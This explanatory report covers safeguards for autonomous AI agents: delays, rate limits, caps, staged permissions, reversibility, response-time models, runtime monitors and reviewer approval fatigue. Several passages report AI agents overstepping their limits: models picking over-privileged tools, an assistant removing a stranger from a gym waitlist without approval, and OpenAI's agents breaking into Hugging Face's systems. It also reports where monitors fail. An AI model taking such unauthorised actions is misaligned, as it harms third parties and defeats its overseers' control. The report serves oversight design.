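# Deliberate time delays and graduated permissions as safeguards for autonomous AI agents

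## What these safeguards are and when they apply

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by calling tools in a loop, with little or no human input between steps. People use agents mostly to write software, but also to handle customer requests and financial transactions. An agent works so fast that it can do a lot of damage before anyone notices. Time delays and graduated permissions are safeguards against this. A time delay postpones the effect of an agent's request, or the agent's full use of a new power. Graduated permissions expand an agent's powers in steps.

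### Agents, tools, credentials and environments

The model at the centre of an agent, usually a large language model, only produces text. A surrounding program turns that text into actions. The program gives the model a task and a list of tools, which are functions such as "read this file", "send this email" or "issue this refund". The model writes a request to use one of them, the program runs the request and returns the result, and the model writes its next request. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) similarly defines agents as AI systems with tools that let them take actions. Many of the safeguards apply after the model makes a request and before the program runs it.

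Many tools need a credential, a secret that proves the right to use a system. One common kind is an API token, a string of characters that one program presents to another. A credential gives its holder every permission the system has attached to it, which is often more than the task requires.

The environment is all the systems, data and people that the agent's actions can reach. In a live environment, the customers and the money are real. A sandbox is an isolated environment meant to keep the agent's actions from affecting anything outside it.

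A hypothetical agent issues refunds to a company's customers. Until now it has worked on a test copy of the payment system, but it has just received a credential for the live system. The same credential lets it submit bulk payout files, each of which lists many recipients and amounts. A mistaken refund costs the company $200 on average, while a file with 1,000 payments of that size moves $200,000 in a single tool call.

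### Why a change of access is the risky moment

Even a long, spotless record of test refunds doesn't show how the refund agent will handle payout files once it receives the live credential, because until then it could not submit one or move real money. Existing faults also become more expensive, even if they are no more frequent. Occasionally issuing the same refund twice is only a nuisance in a test system, but each duplicate costs $200 in the live one.

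An agent given a new power may use it when the task doesn't require it. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in eleven models with 544 simulated tasks. For each task the model had three tools with narrow powers and three with broader ones, and any of the six could do the whole job. For a question about a calendar, for example, a narrow tool might read only the calendar, while a broad one could also open the user's email and files. The researchers made some calls to the narrow tools fail for temporary reasons unrelated to privileges, such as a connection error. Six of the eleven models used a broad tool before trying all three narrow ones in more than 30% of the tasks.

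Stronger models did much better. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 all stayed below 10%, and newer models may do better still. When GPT-5.2 did choose a broad tool, it was mostly after trying narrow ones. It did so at once in 5 cases, after trying one narrow tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. *FORTIS* (2026), a benchmark of the same tendency, describes models that choose a broad tool because a request involves several targets, when repeating a narrow one would have been enough. A refund agent with access to the payout file would meet both conditions if it had forty customers to repay and the payment system had just timed out twice.

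Attackers are another reason to examine changes in an agent's access closely. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. The organisation evaluates the agent's permissions only once, at deployment. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and gains all of the agent's privileges, which are enough to change contracts and approve payments without triggering an alert. A new tool can therefore be harmless by itself but dangerous when used by an agent that already holds a powerful credential. The agencies recommend evaluating agents under changes of tools, models and access, which is more demanding than checking the new tool alone.

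### Least privilege

The simplest safeguard is to withhold permissions that an agent doesn't need. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out eight design principles for access control, including least privilege, the principle that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder recommended this mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to audit when someone misuses a privilege.

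Under this principle, the company should issue the refund agent a credential that covers single refunds, which are its job, but not payout files. This is harder in practice, because a payment provider may not offer so narrow a credential. An agent's job is also less definite than that of a 1975 program, because the model works out the steps as it goes and nobody has written down in advance which tools those steps will need.

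Least privilege also leaves some risk, because the refund agent needs to move real money and can do so wrongly within its permissions. Permissions also change, and Saltzer and Schroeder judged the provisions for changing them to be at least as important as the initial specification. They wanted systems to check every access for authority and to update stored authorisation decisions when authority changes. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a case where this doesn't happen. A customer support agent keeps relying on stored authorisation decisions after an attacker has compromised one of its components, and the attacker moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

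### Six ways to restrict an agent

For the powers that an agent must have, or will have one day, operators can restrict time, speed, amount or scope.

| Safeguard | What it restricts | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold**: a delay between the agent's request for an action and the moment the action becomes final | Time, for a single action | Money leaves the account some time after the agent requests a refund |
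| **Rate limit**: a bound on how many actions the agent may take per unit of time | Speed | Ten refunds an hour |
| **Cap**: a bound on the total the agent may spend, change or delete, at whatever speed | Amount | $10,000 in all, until a person resets the count |
| **Waiting period**: a delay between the agent's getting something new and its full use | Time, for a whole power | Payout files stay off for the first weeks with the live credential |
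| **Staged environments**: a series of environments, from sandbox to live system, through which the agent moves in order | Scope: what its actions can reach | The test system, then a few live customers, then all of them |
| **Permission level**: a defined set of actions that the agent may take, with the human approval each needs | Scope: what it may do | Single refunds allowed, payout files only with a manager's approval |

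Rate limits, which restrict how fast an agent can act, are easy to confuse with caps, which restrict the total. An agent limited to ten refunds an hour, averaging $200 each, can still pay out $48,000 a day if it runs day and night. A $10,000 cap stops it after about fifty refunds, however long they take. Both safeguards depend on what the operator counts. If the rate limit counts tool calls, a file of 1,000 payouts counts as one call.

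A hold and a waiting period are both delays, but people can use them differently. During a hold, people can inspect a specific refund, including the name and amount. A waiting period comes before the agent has fully used its new power, so there may be nothing to inspect. Its value depends on whether anyone uses the time to test the agent or prepare for its mistakes.

### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

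The value of these restrictions depends on what people can still do after the agent has acted. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of action that change the world. A reversible action has an exact inverse. For example, someone who creates a file can delete it. A compensable action has no exact inverse, but a further action can lead to an acceptable state, usually at some cost. For example, a traveller can cancel a ticket and pay a fee. An irreversible action has no available compensation, or the cost of compensation is prohibitive. The paper gives a settled payment as an example, and *Task-State Governance* (2026) also classes completed financial settlements as irreversible.

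The scheme resembles the "saga" from database theory, which Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem introduced in 1987. A saga splits a long transaction into short ones and pairs each with a step that compensates for it if a later transaction fails.

Zhai and colleagues derive from their definitions that how hard an action is to undo depends on the action, not the agent. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but it cannot recall a payment that has settled. Making actions easier to undo requires changing the tools, for example by adding a hold, which moves the irreversible step to a later point. While a refund sits in a queue, cancelling it is an exact inverse. Once the money has reached the customer, the company can ask for it back or set it against a later purchase, which is compensation at best. If a payout file has sent money to strangers who have since withdrawn it, even compensation may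 be impossible.

Whether an action is truly reversible is a stricter question than whether the software has an undo button. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, require three things for exact restoration:

- a full record of the prior state;
- the ability of whoever acted to write that state back without another person's help;
- no outside party that has seen, received or acted on the change.

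A refund fails the third condition once it arrives. A small case from August 2026 seems to fail the second. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an ABC News report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list, which the user had not explicitly approved and the assistant could not reverse. The gym's staff could perhaps reverse it, but only if somebody noticed and asked them.

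An action can also become less reversible over time. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, restoring a saved copy of a file removed the agent's edit, but in all eight cases where a second writer had since changed the file, it also erased that writer's work.

They also labelled 536 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other software. They judged that 333 of the tools change nothing. Of the other 203, they classed 115 (57%) as irreversible and only 31 as restorable. These are draft labels made with AI assistance. When Sufi re-rated a sample, also with AI assistance, only about half of the ratings matched. In most of the mismatches, Sufi rated the tool as harder to undo than the draft did, so the draft may well be too optimistic.

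Waghmare and Sufi counted tools, whereas Anthropic counted calls and got a much lower figure. Of about a million calls by its customers' agents, 0.8% appeared irreversible. Anthropic's own model classified the calls, nearly half of them came from software engineering, and the company could not always tell real actions from simulated ones. Still, the two results are compatible, because many available tools can be used for irreversible actions, but everyday work rarely involves such actions. An agent's ordinary work record will therefore contain few of them, which makes it a poor guide to how the agent handles them.

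Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) conclude in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that irreversible tasks, such as executing a trade or deleting a database, need tighter limits on an agent's authority than drafting an email does.

### Objection and approval

An agent's action can be held for human review under one of two rules. Under an objection rule, the action goes ahead when the hold expires unless someone has stopped it. Under an approval rule, the action waits until someone approves it. A refund awaiting review may look the same on the reviewer's screen under either rule, but if nobody responds, it goes ahead only under the objection rule.

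Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, which bases access on permission rather than exclusion, is the classic argument for the stricter rule. A faulty mechanism that grants permission tends to fail by refusing access, which people soon notice, whereas one that excludes tends to fail by allowing access, which can go unnoticed in normal use. Suppose the alert about a $200,000 payout file lands in the spam folder of a manager on holiday. If the payments need the manager's approval, they are late and somebody complains, but if they go out unless the manager objects, the money is gone. Saltzer and Schroeder also used the word "prescript" for a rule that must be followed before access is allowed, which gives a human the chance to judge whether the access is needed.

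Approval has its own drawback, since a person must act every time and the number of requests can defeat the purpose. In 2023, *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI, proposed barring agents from some actions entirely and requiring a user's approval for others, such as a large irreversible financial transaction. It also suggested that agents "time out" at intervals until a human reviews and reauthorises them. But it warned that users who must approve many decisions will make each one quickly and consider it less, and left open whether minimum review times would keep approval from becoming a rubber stamp.

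For less serious actions, they preferred a lighter method, a ledger that the user can read afterwards, provided that actions reviewed only after the fact are easier to reverse. The same reasoning applies to objection rules, under which an action also goes ahead if nobody responds. There is a fair case for using an objection rule while a single refund is still in the queue, and for requiring approval before any payout file. The Australian Signals Directorate adds that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

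Usage figures are weak evidence of how often companies require a person to approve an agent's actions rather than just allowing someone to stop them. Anthropic found that 73% of the tool calls in its sample appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. That includes a manager who must sign off on each payment, but it may also include one who could have stopped a payment.

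## How much time a person needs to stop an agent

Under an objection rule, a hold only helps if someone stops the action before the hold expires. The response time, which runs from the start of a harmful action or request until someone stops it, must therefore be shorter than the hold. Much of that time can pass before anyone looks at the request.

### From the request to the stop

Suppose the refund agent can now submit payout files, and it submits one with 2,500 payments averaging $200, or $500,000. It has read the wrong column of a spreadsheet, so the money would go to the wrong accounts. The payment system holds the file, and a manager can cancel it. The times below are invented.

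| Step | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | The payment system writes the request to a log | 5 minutes |
| Flagged | A check that runs every half hour finds unknown payees and sends an alert | 25 minutes |
| Seen | The manager comes out of a meeting and opens the alert | 2 hours |
| Understood | The manager compares the file with the refund requests and finds the error | 1 hour |
| Decided on | The manager and a colleague in finance agree to cancel | 20 minutes |
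| Stopped | The manager cancels the file and the payment system confirms it | 10 minutes |

The response takes four hours. A three-hour hold would have expired while the manager was still studying the file, and the company would have suffered both the delay and the loss. The alert went unopened for two of those hours, so a second person on call would save more time than a clearer alert.

Any of these steps can also fail. The check may not cover payees, or the alert may go to someone who has left the company. Staff can investigate an alert and decide that nothing needs stopping. This happened at OpenAI in June 2026, two weeks before its agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

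Published descriptions of agents cover how to see what an agent did much better than how to stop it or recover from its mistakes. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public sources, mostly research papers. Records of the agent's actions were clearly visible in 37 of them, the points at which someone could stop it in 6, and ways to recover from a wrong action in 2. Developers may have controls they don't publish, but the gap is still striking because the sample favoured sources with a lot of technical detail. A company that has only a log can trace a wrong payment afterwards but can't stop it.

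### The chance of stopping a harmful action

A simple model separates being late from never noticing. Let D be the length of the delay, q the chance that anyone ever notices the problem, and T the mean response time when someone does. If response times follow an exponential distribution, the chance of stopping the action is

P(stop) = q(1 − exp(−D/T))

Here exp(−D/T) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power −D/T. It gives the share of responses that take longer than the delay D and so come too late. A delay equal to the mean response time T is long enough for 63% of responses, twice the mean is long enough for 86%, and three times the mean is long enough for 95%.

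With q = 0.8 and T = 4 hours, a four-hour hold stops 51% of harmful files, an eight-hour hold 69% and a twelve-hour hold 76%. Holds of a week and a year both stop 80%. The part in brackets can never exceed 1, so no delay raises P above q. One harmful file in five goes through however long the company waits, because nobody will object to it.

Raising q requires better logs, better checks or more attentive staff. An approval rule would stop files that nobody looks at, but a manager can still miss an error and approve a faulty file. The model also assumes that anyone who notices a problem stops it. If staff sometimes notice a problem but let the action continue, q must be the chance that they notice it and decide to act.

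### The cheapest delay

Waiting has a price, such as customers who complain about late money and staff who answer them. Let c be the cost of each hour of delay, p the chance that a given file is harmful, and L the loss if a harmful file goes through. The expected cost per file is

cD + pL(1 − P)

Another hour of delay costs c. It also lowers the expected loss, at a rate of (pqL/T) exp(−D/T) per hour, which shrinks as the delay grows because fewer and fewer responses are still to come. Lengthening the delay pays until the saving has fallen to c. Setting the two equal and solving for D gives

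D* = T ln(pqL/(cT))

where ln is the natural logarithm. If pqL is at most cT, even the first minute of delay costs more than it saves, and the cheapest delay is none.

Suppose one payout file in 1,000 is harmful and causes a loss of $500,000, and each hour of delay costs $10. As before, q is 0.8 and T is 4 hours, so pqL is $400 and cT is $40. The delay with the lowest expected cost, D*, is then 4 × ln 10, or about 9.2 hours. Without a delay, the expected loss is $500 per file. With a delay of 9.2 hours, the expected cost is about $232: $92 for waiting, $40 for problems that someone notices too late, and $100 for problems that nobody notices. Doubling the delay to 18.4 hours would raise the total to $288.

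Changing one assumption at a time gives quite different answers:

| Assumption changed | Cost with no delay | Cheapest delay | Cost with that delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $500 | 9.2 hours | $232 |
| Mean response takes 2 hours | $500 | 6.0 hours | $180 |
| Mean response takes 24 hours | $500 | 12.3 hours | $463 |
| 95% of problems noticed | $500 | 9.9 hours | $164 |
| One file in 100 harmful | $5,000 | 18.4 hours | $1,224 |
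| One file in 10,000 harmful | $50 | None | $50 |

Slower staff justify a longer delay only up to a point. As the mean response time T rises, the cheapest delay lengthens to about 15 hours and then shrinks. Once T reaches 40 hours, no delay is worth its cost. A company whose managers take two days to open alerts would do better to require approval for payout files or cap their size.

The chance p is the hardest number to obtain because harmful files are rare. A tenfold error in p lengthens or shortens the cheapest delay by 9.2 hours, which is enough to eliminate a sensible hold. The estimate of L should include other people's losses. A company that could not survive losing $500,000 should use a longer delay than the one that minimizes average cost.

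For a single $200 refund with the same p and q, pqL is only 16 cents. A hold is worthwhile only if an hour's wait costs the company less than 4 cents. That may well be true when the customer expects the refund within a week anyway.

### When the exponential assumption fails

The exponential form is an assumption that makes the algebra easy. It implies that the first minute of a delay is the most valuable, and that a person who hasn't responded after ten hours is as likely to respond in the next hour as someone who has just received the alert. Real responses rarely work like this. For example, nobody can read an alert, check 2,500 payments and cancel them within ten seconds.

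Suppose instead that every response takes at least two hours, plus an exponentially distributed time that averages another two hours. The mean is still four hours, but a 90-minute hold now stops nothing and costs $15. A short hold is therefore worse than none, a result the original formula can never produce. The cheapest hold is about 8.0 hours, at a total cost of $200.

A few very slow responses, by contrast, can shorten the cheapest delay. If nine responses in ten average one hour and the tenth averages 31 hours, the mean is again four hours, but the cheapest delay falls to about 3.7 hours, at a total cost of $181. Nearly all the quick responses arrive by then, and waiting for the slow ones costs more than it saves.

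It also matters when the agent submits the file. If it does so at 5 p.m. on a Friday, a 9.2-hour hold expires shortly after 2 a.m. on Saturday, when the office is empty. Both q and T may also depend on how many holds the company imposes, because people who face a long queue of alerts respond later and look less closely.

Unlike the formula, the ceiling holds for any distribution of response times. P equals q times the share of responses that arrive within D, so it can't exceed q. To find the best D, a company needs to know its own distribution, and it can learn some of this from drills. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has done this for reactor operators. One NRC method splits an operator's recovery from an accident into a diagnosis phase and an action phase, and estimates the diagnosis phase using curves from simulator tests that relate time to reliability.

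### Time margins at nuclear plants

Nuclear engineers have long had to decide when a safety plan may rely on a person, and the American Nuclear Society (ANS) has published a standard on the subject since 1984. The criteria in an early version help determine whether an operator may carry out a safety action or the plant must do it automatically. Another version sets minimum times that a plant's design must allow before a safety analysis can count on an operator. ANS warns against using these minimums as estimates of how fast operators really act. The current edition, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), also covers validating and tracking the time that such actions need.

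If a plant's design can't give people enough time to act, the plant needs an automatic system. Likewise, an agent's operator who expects a person to respond in four hours, but can hold an action for only ten minutes, should have software block the action.

The NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007) gives more detail on fires, during which staff may have to leave the control room and work valves or circuit breakers by hand. It compares the time available, from the first cue until the harm occurs, with the time people need to diagnose the problem, collect equipment, travel, act and check the result. An action is feasible if people can complete it in the time available. It is reliable only if different crews can do so dependably under varying conditions, so a crew that succeeds once in three attempts has shown feasibility but not reliability.

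In one worked example, a fire threatens a plant's cooling-water system, and staff have to switch to a second set of equipment and protect it. The drill takes 24 minutes. Detecting and locating the fire takes 5 minutes, bringing two operators to the control room for instructions takes 3, and getting them to their posts takes 4. Staff spend the remaining 12 minutes, half the total, starting the second system, cutting power to several valves, closing another by hand and checking that everything works.

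Six experts then estimated how long the same work would take in a real fire, with smoke, poor communications, water on the floor and differences between crews. Their estimates ranged from roughly 1.25 to 2 times the drill time and averaged about 1.5 times. In a harder version, where three valves had already closed by themselves, the basic time rose to 32 minutes and the experts' estimates ranged from 43 to 60 minutes.

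The panel decided that people should have at least twice as long as a job takes in a drill, so a 24-minute job should have at least 48 minutes available. The extra time also had to include some for people to correct their own mistakes. But the panel was working on a regulation that the NRC later abandoned, and the NRC warns that a factor of two is not a general requirement.

Doubling the refund company's four hours gives eight, close to the formula's 9.2. The match is partly a coincidence, because the formula depends on costs and probabilities that the nuclear margin does not include. The margin also doubles a time measured in a drill, whereas T is the mean of real responses. A plant's fire crew has detectors, written procedures and regular practice, but a wrong payout file may look like any other, and adding a margin to T does not raise a low q.

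The panel's advice on drills is easier to transfer. It wanted operators to start as far away as they might reasonably be, and it opposed choosing the most recently trained crew and letting it prepare. A company could submit a harmless but obviously wrong payout file on a busy afternoon, without telling the manager, and time the response. This drill would still miss some delays, but operators' own estimates are a poor substitute for it. The NRC notes evidence that operators can underestimate how long their actions take.

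### How fast intruders move and how slowly defenders notice

Computer security has the most data on how quickly organisations notice harmful activity. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) found that criminal intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first system they accessed to others, a measure called "breakout time". The fastest took 27 seconds. Among more than 750 incidents handled by another security company, Palo Alto Networks, the fastest quarter of intruders stole data within 72 minutes, down from 285 minutes a year earlier, according to KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026). CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) describes a group that stole data less than five minutes after taking over an account.

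Defenders often need days or months to detect an intruder. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days in cases that Google's security firm Mandiant investigated in 2025. For espionage, the median was 122 days. The victim organisation found the first evidence itself in 52% of all cases, up from 43% in 2024.

Comparing 14 days with 29 minutes, a ratio of about 700 to 1, exaggerates the gap. The figures come from different firms and incidents, and many of the slow cases involve spies who work hard to stay hidden. Mandiant attributes the rise in its median, from 11 days to 14, largely to long-running espionage and to North Koreans who get hired as IT workers. A mistaken agent usually doesn't hide its requests, and its operator can decide in advance what to log.

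SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) relates that IBM's annual survey of data breaches found a mean of 183 days to identify a breach and 64 more to contain it. About three-quarters of the time therefore passed before the organisation knew that it had a problem. A hold of a few hours doesn't help with a problem that is noticed after two weeks, so in practice q is the chance of noticing a problem in time for the hold to help.

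Sorting the signals is a large part of the difficulty. CrowdStrike's hunting service produces more than 14 million leads a day and sends its customers about 36,000 alerts a year, or about one alert for every 140,000 leads. Software has to do most of the sorting. CrowdStrike reports that AI agents now trigger leads at 2.5 times the rate of humans.

A delay that once gave defenders enough time can become too short. In 2022, the group that first broke into a network typically took more than eight hours to hand its access to a second group, such as one that spreads ransomware, so staff had a working day to deal with a minor alert. By 2025, Kutscher reports, the median had fallen to 22 seconds, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in.

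A hold gives a person more time to stop an agent, but only for the actions it covers. An intruder who steals the refund agent's credential can submit a payout file within seconds, but the money will not move for 9.2 hours. If the company holds payments but not downloads, the intruder can still copy the customer list immediately.

### Detecting agent failures while the agent is running

Software that monitors an agent could alert a person sooner and make an alert more likely. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* calls for automated monitors that follow an agent as it works and either halt it or alert a human. The paper says that how much monitoring an agent needs depends on the stakes, how reversible its actions are, and what its design enables it to do, such as choosing its own tools. It warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent,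 and that a badly tuned monitor may overwhelm its users or miss critical failures.

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) suggests alerts for unusual sequences of tool calls, repeated failed steps and reasoning that departs from the expected pattern. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) tested several kinds of monitor on 2,823 agent runs, many of which had a deliberately introduced fault, such as a corrupted tool result or an endless loop.

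A statistical monitor learns what healthy runs look like and raises an alarm when a run deviates, taking less than a millisecond per step. Another kind of monitor uses fixed checks, which recompute the agent's reported total from the tool results it received and confirm that it made every required call. In a comparison on the same runs, the statistical monitor caught 54% of failures and raised false alarms on 17% of healthy runs. The fixed checks caught 96% of failures, with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs. On a later set of runs, they caught 93%, with no false alarms in 64 healthy runs.

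Dubey also had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judge some of the runs. The model caught 55% of the failures and raised false alarms on 5% of healthy runs. It detected every case in which the agent had drifted from its goal, but only 18% of the cases with corrupted information. The statistical monitor caught all of the corrupted cases in the same data, so the two are more useful together than either one's overall detection rate indicates.

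These results come from small or older models, and mostly from faults that Dubey planted. A stronger model would probably judge better. The fixed checks also depend on having an answer that software can recompute. They suit payout files because a program can match every payment to an approved refund. A check for whether an agent has given a customer good advice is much harder to write.

If these detection rates carried over to the payout file and every alert led to a response, the lowest expected cost per file would be about $342 with the judge's 55% detection rate and about $159 with the fixed checks' 96% rate. False alarms would add to both costs. If one file in 1,000 is harmful, a judge that wrongly flags 5% of the good files produces about 95 false alarms for each harmful file it catches. The fixed checks raised no false alarms in 127 healthy runs, but that result is statistically compatible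 with a true false-alarm rate of about 2%, or about 20 per 1,000 files.

A monitor tuned to one agent may fail on another. When Dubey tuned the statistical monitor on one model and used it on a second, it raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs and was no better than chance at telling healthy runs from bad ones. Retuning it on the second model restored most of its accuracy. An operator who replaces an agent's model will therefore probably need to retune the monitor too, at the time when the agent's behaviour is least familiar.

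Other researchers try to predict whether a run will fail. A common measure is the chance that a predictor gives a failed run a higher risk score than a successful one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. According to *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026), Cho and colleagues reached 0.94 on simulated telecoms support and 0.80 on software tasks. But they used complete records of the runs, which are available only once it's too late to intervene. A predictor can also score well merely by recognising hard tasks, which doesn't help an operator who already knows that payout files are risky and needs to know which file is wrong. To control for task difficulty, the paper compares failed and successful runs of the same model on the same task.

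Some predictors can assess a run before it finishes. Wang and colleagues' system restarts runs that look unpromising, which cuts the amount of text the model processes by 15% to 20% while wrongly flagging 5% of good runs. This reduces computing costs, but it doesn't establish that the system flags a run before the agent takes a harmful action.

A person may have very little time to stop an agent. Dubey also tested the statistical monitor on 771 failed runs from another research project. Of these, 61% ended within three steps of going wrong, and only 7% lasted nine steps or more. With its threshold set for 5% false alarms, the monitor caught 5% of the failures. An agent may take only seconds per step, so a person who gets an alert at the second step can't be expected to act before the fourth.

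Software can sometimes make the correction itself. Dubey returned each flagged run to the last step where the agent had gathered facts and let it continue from there. This rescued 45% of the failures, compared with 16% when the agent tried again, and raised the overall success rate from 52% to 73%. But rewinding an agent doesn't recover money it has already sent, so the check on a payout file has to finish before the hold expires.

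## What reviewers do with the time they are given

A hold gives reviewers time, but they may spend it on other requests or approve the action after a glance. Both become more likely as agents send them more requests.

### Queues

Suppose one reviewer at the refund company can handle 20 requests an hour on average, and the agents send 18. The reviewer can keep up, but a queue still forms because requests arrive irregularly and some take longer to check than others. In the simplest queueing model, requests arrive at random at an average rate λ, and the reviewer handles them in order at an average rate μ, with exponentially distributed review times. The mean time from request to decision is then 1/(μ − λ), and the share of requests that wait longer than t for a decision is exp(−(μ − λ)t).

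| Requests per hour | Mean time to a decision | Share taking over an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 minutes | under 0.01% |
| 15 | 12 minutes | 0.7% |
| 18 | 30 minutes | 13.5% |
| 19.5 | 2 hours | 61% |

Going from 18 requests an hour to 19.5 adds 8% to the work but quadruples the mean time. At 20 an hour or more, the queue grows without limit.

If each request executes after an hour unless the reviewer objects, 13.5% of requests go through unreviewed when 18 arrive per hour, and 61% when 19.5 arrive. The reviewer is hardly ever idle, but at the higher rate spends most of the day checking actions that have already happened. If the software dropped each request from the queue once its hour had passed, and stopped a request's countdown when the reviewer opened it, only about 3.5% would go through unreviewed at the higher rate, though someone would still have to check those afterwards. If requests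 needed the reviewer's approval instead, none would go through unreviewed, but the agents would wait two hours on average, which would give their users a reason to turn the reviews off.

A second reviewer working from the same queue at the same speed would cut the two-hour mean to about four minutes. A single reviewer could get it below six minutes by spending two minutes on each request instead of three. After that speed-up, the company's records would show a short queue and prompt decisions, with no sign that the checks had worsened. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the general problem "oversight saturation" and warns that it can set in long before any failure reveals it.

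### How readily people approve

Approval fatigue is the habit of approving requests without much thought after seeing many of them. Researchers studied similar habits long before AI agents existed. Rainer Böhme and Stefan Köpsell published a field experiment on consent dialogs in 2010, and Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt published a large field study of browser security warnings in 2013. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) conclude from this work that people accept dialogs that look like familiar boilerplate, and that a warning's effectiveness depends strongly on its design.

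Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier figure was 93%. A high rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most prompts probably concern harmless commands. When the agent presents a whole plan, users reject it 39% of the time, though many may only want the work done differently. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off.

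Measuring carelessness requires sending reviewers a request they should refuse. Anthropic had a research vendor do this with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what, and they had little to lose in the test environment. Fatigue may not explain the whole decline, because people who click fastest may also reach 50 prompts soonest. Even so, 17% is a poor result for people who had seen few prompts.

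Professionals describe themselves as more careful than that. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. About three-quarters said they check more closely when an agent wants to write, delete or gain higher privileges. One interviewee said that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the purpose of a fast tool. Another said that with three hours to deliver some work, they would read nothing, test the result and ship it.

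Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated day in which an agent handled email, a calendar and a trip to the airport. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for its tasks and 7 overreached, for example by reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. One group decided on every action. For a second group, a language model allowed 8 actions and referred the other 10 to the participant, including all 7 that overreached. A third group wrote standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

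| Design | Requests shown per person | Overreaching requests approved | Overreaching actions carried out, of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person decides on every action | 18 | 40% | 2.8 |
| Model passes on some actions | 10 | 46% | 3.2 |
| Person writes standing rules | 10.9 | 67% | 4.2 |

The standing rules gave the weakest protection, mainly because they seldom settled a request in advance. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day, and they usually approved. Yan can't tell why this group approved more often, because some of its members joined later, without random assignment, and members saw only the requests that their own rules had left open.

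Participants may welcome an action that nobody asked for, so these approval rates aren't error rates. In each group, 84% to 100% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight. The 35% to 74% who let it read private messages are harder to explain. Participants may have been more relaxed because no real messages or money were at stake, but those in all three groups reported a strong sense of control.

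Users often change how they supervise an agent as they gain experience. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of the agent's turns to about 9%. In the terms used here, these users moved from an approval rule towards an objection rule.

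Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring, which is plausible, but the reasons for the interruptions suggest that safety was rarely the main concern. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). The median turn lasts only about 45 seconds. Interrupting is a good way to steer an agent that edits files with a saved history, but a user who checks after a minute is too late to stop a payment.

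### Time spent and problems found

Yan's figures allow a rough check on whether people use extra time well. Participants who decided on all 18 actions spent about 8 seconds on each. Those who saw only 10 spent about 12 seconds on each, yet approved overreaching actions at least as often.

Much longer reviews can fail too. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each work on six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code had a defect that the supplied tests didn't detect. The researchers told participants that the tests covered only basic functionality and let them decide when to move on. Participants missed 43 of 71 defects. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

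Participants spent an average of 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed the defect and 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found it. Part of the difference is the time it takes to fix a defect after finding it, so making everyone wait ten minutes would not necessarily help them find more defects. Skill also seems to matter. The six beginners found 17% of the defects and the seven advanced programmers found 57%, though both groups were small.

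An obvious failure made people more alert, but apparently not for long. Participants found 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed its tests, but only 1 of 11 when a faultless task came between the failure and the hidden defect. A company that occasionally tests its reviewers with a wrong but harmless payout file should therefore not expect one test to keep them alert for a month.

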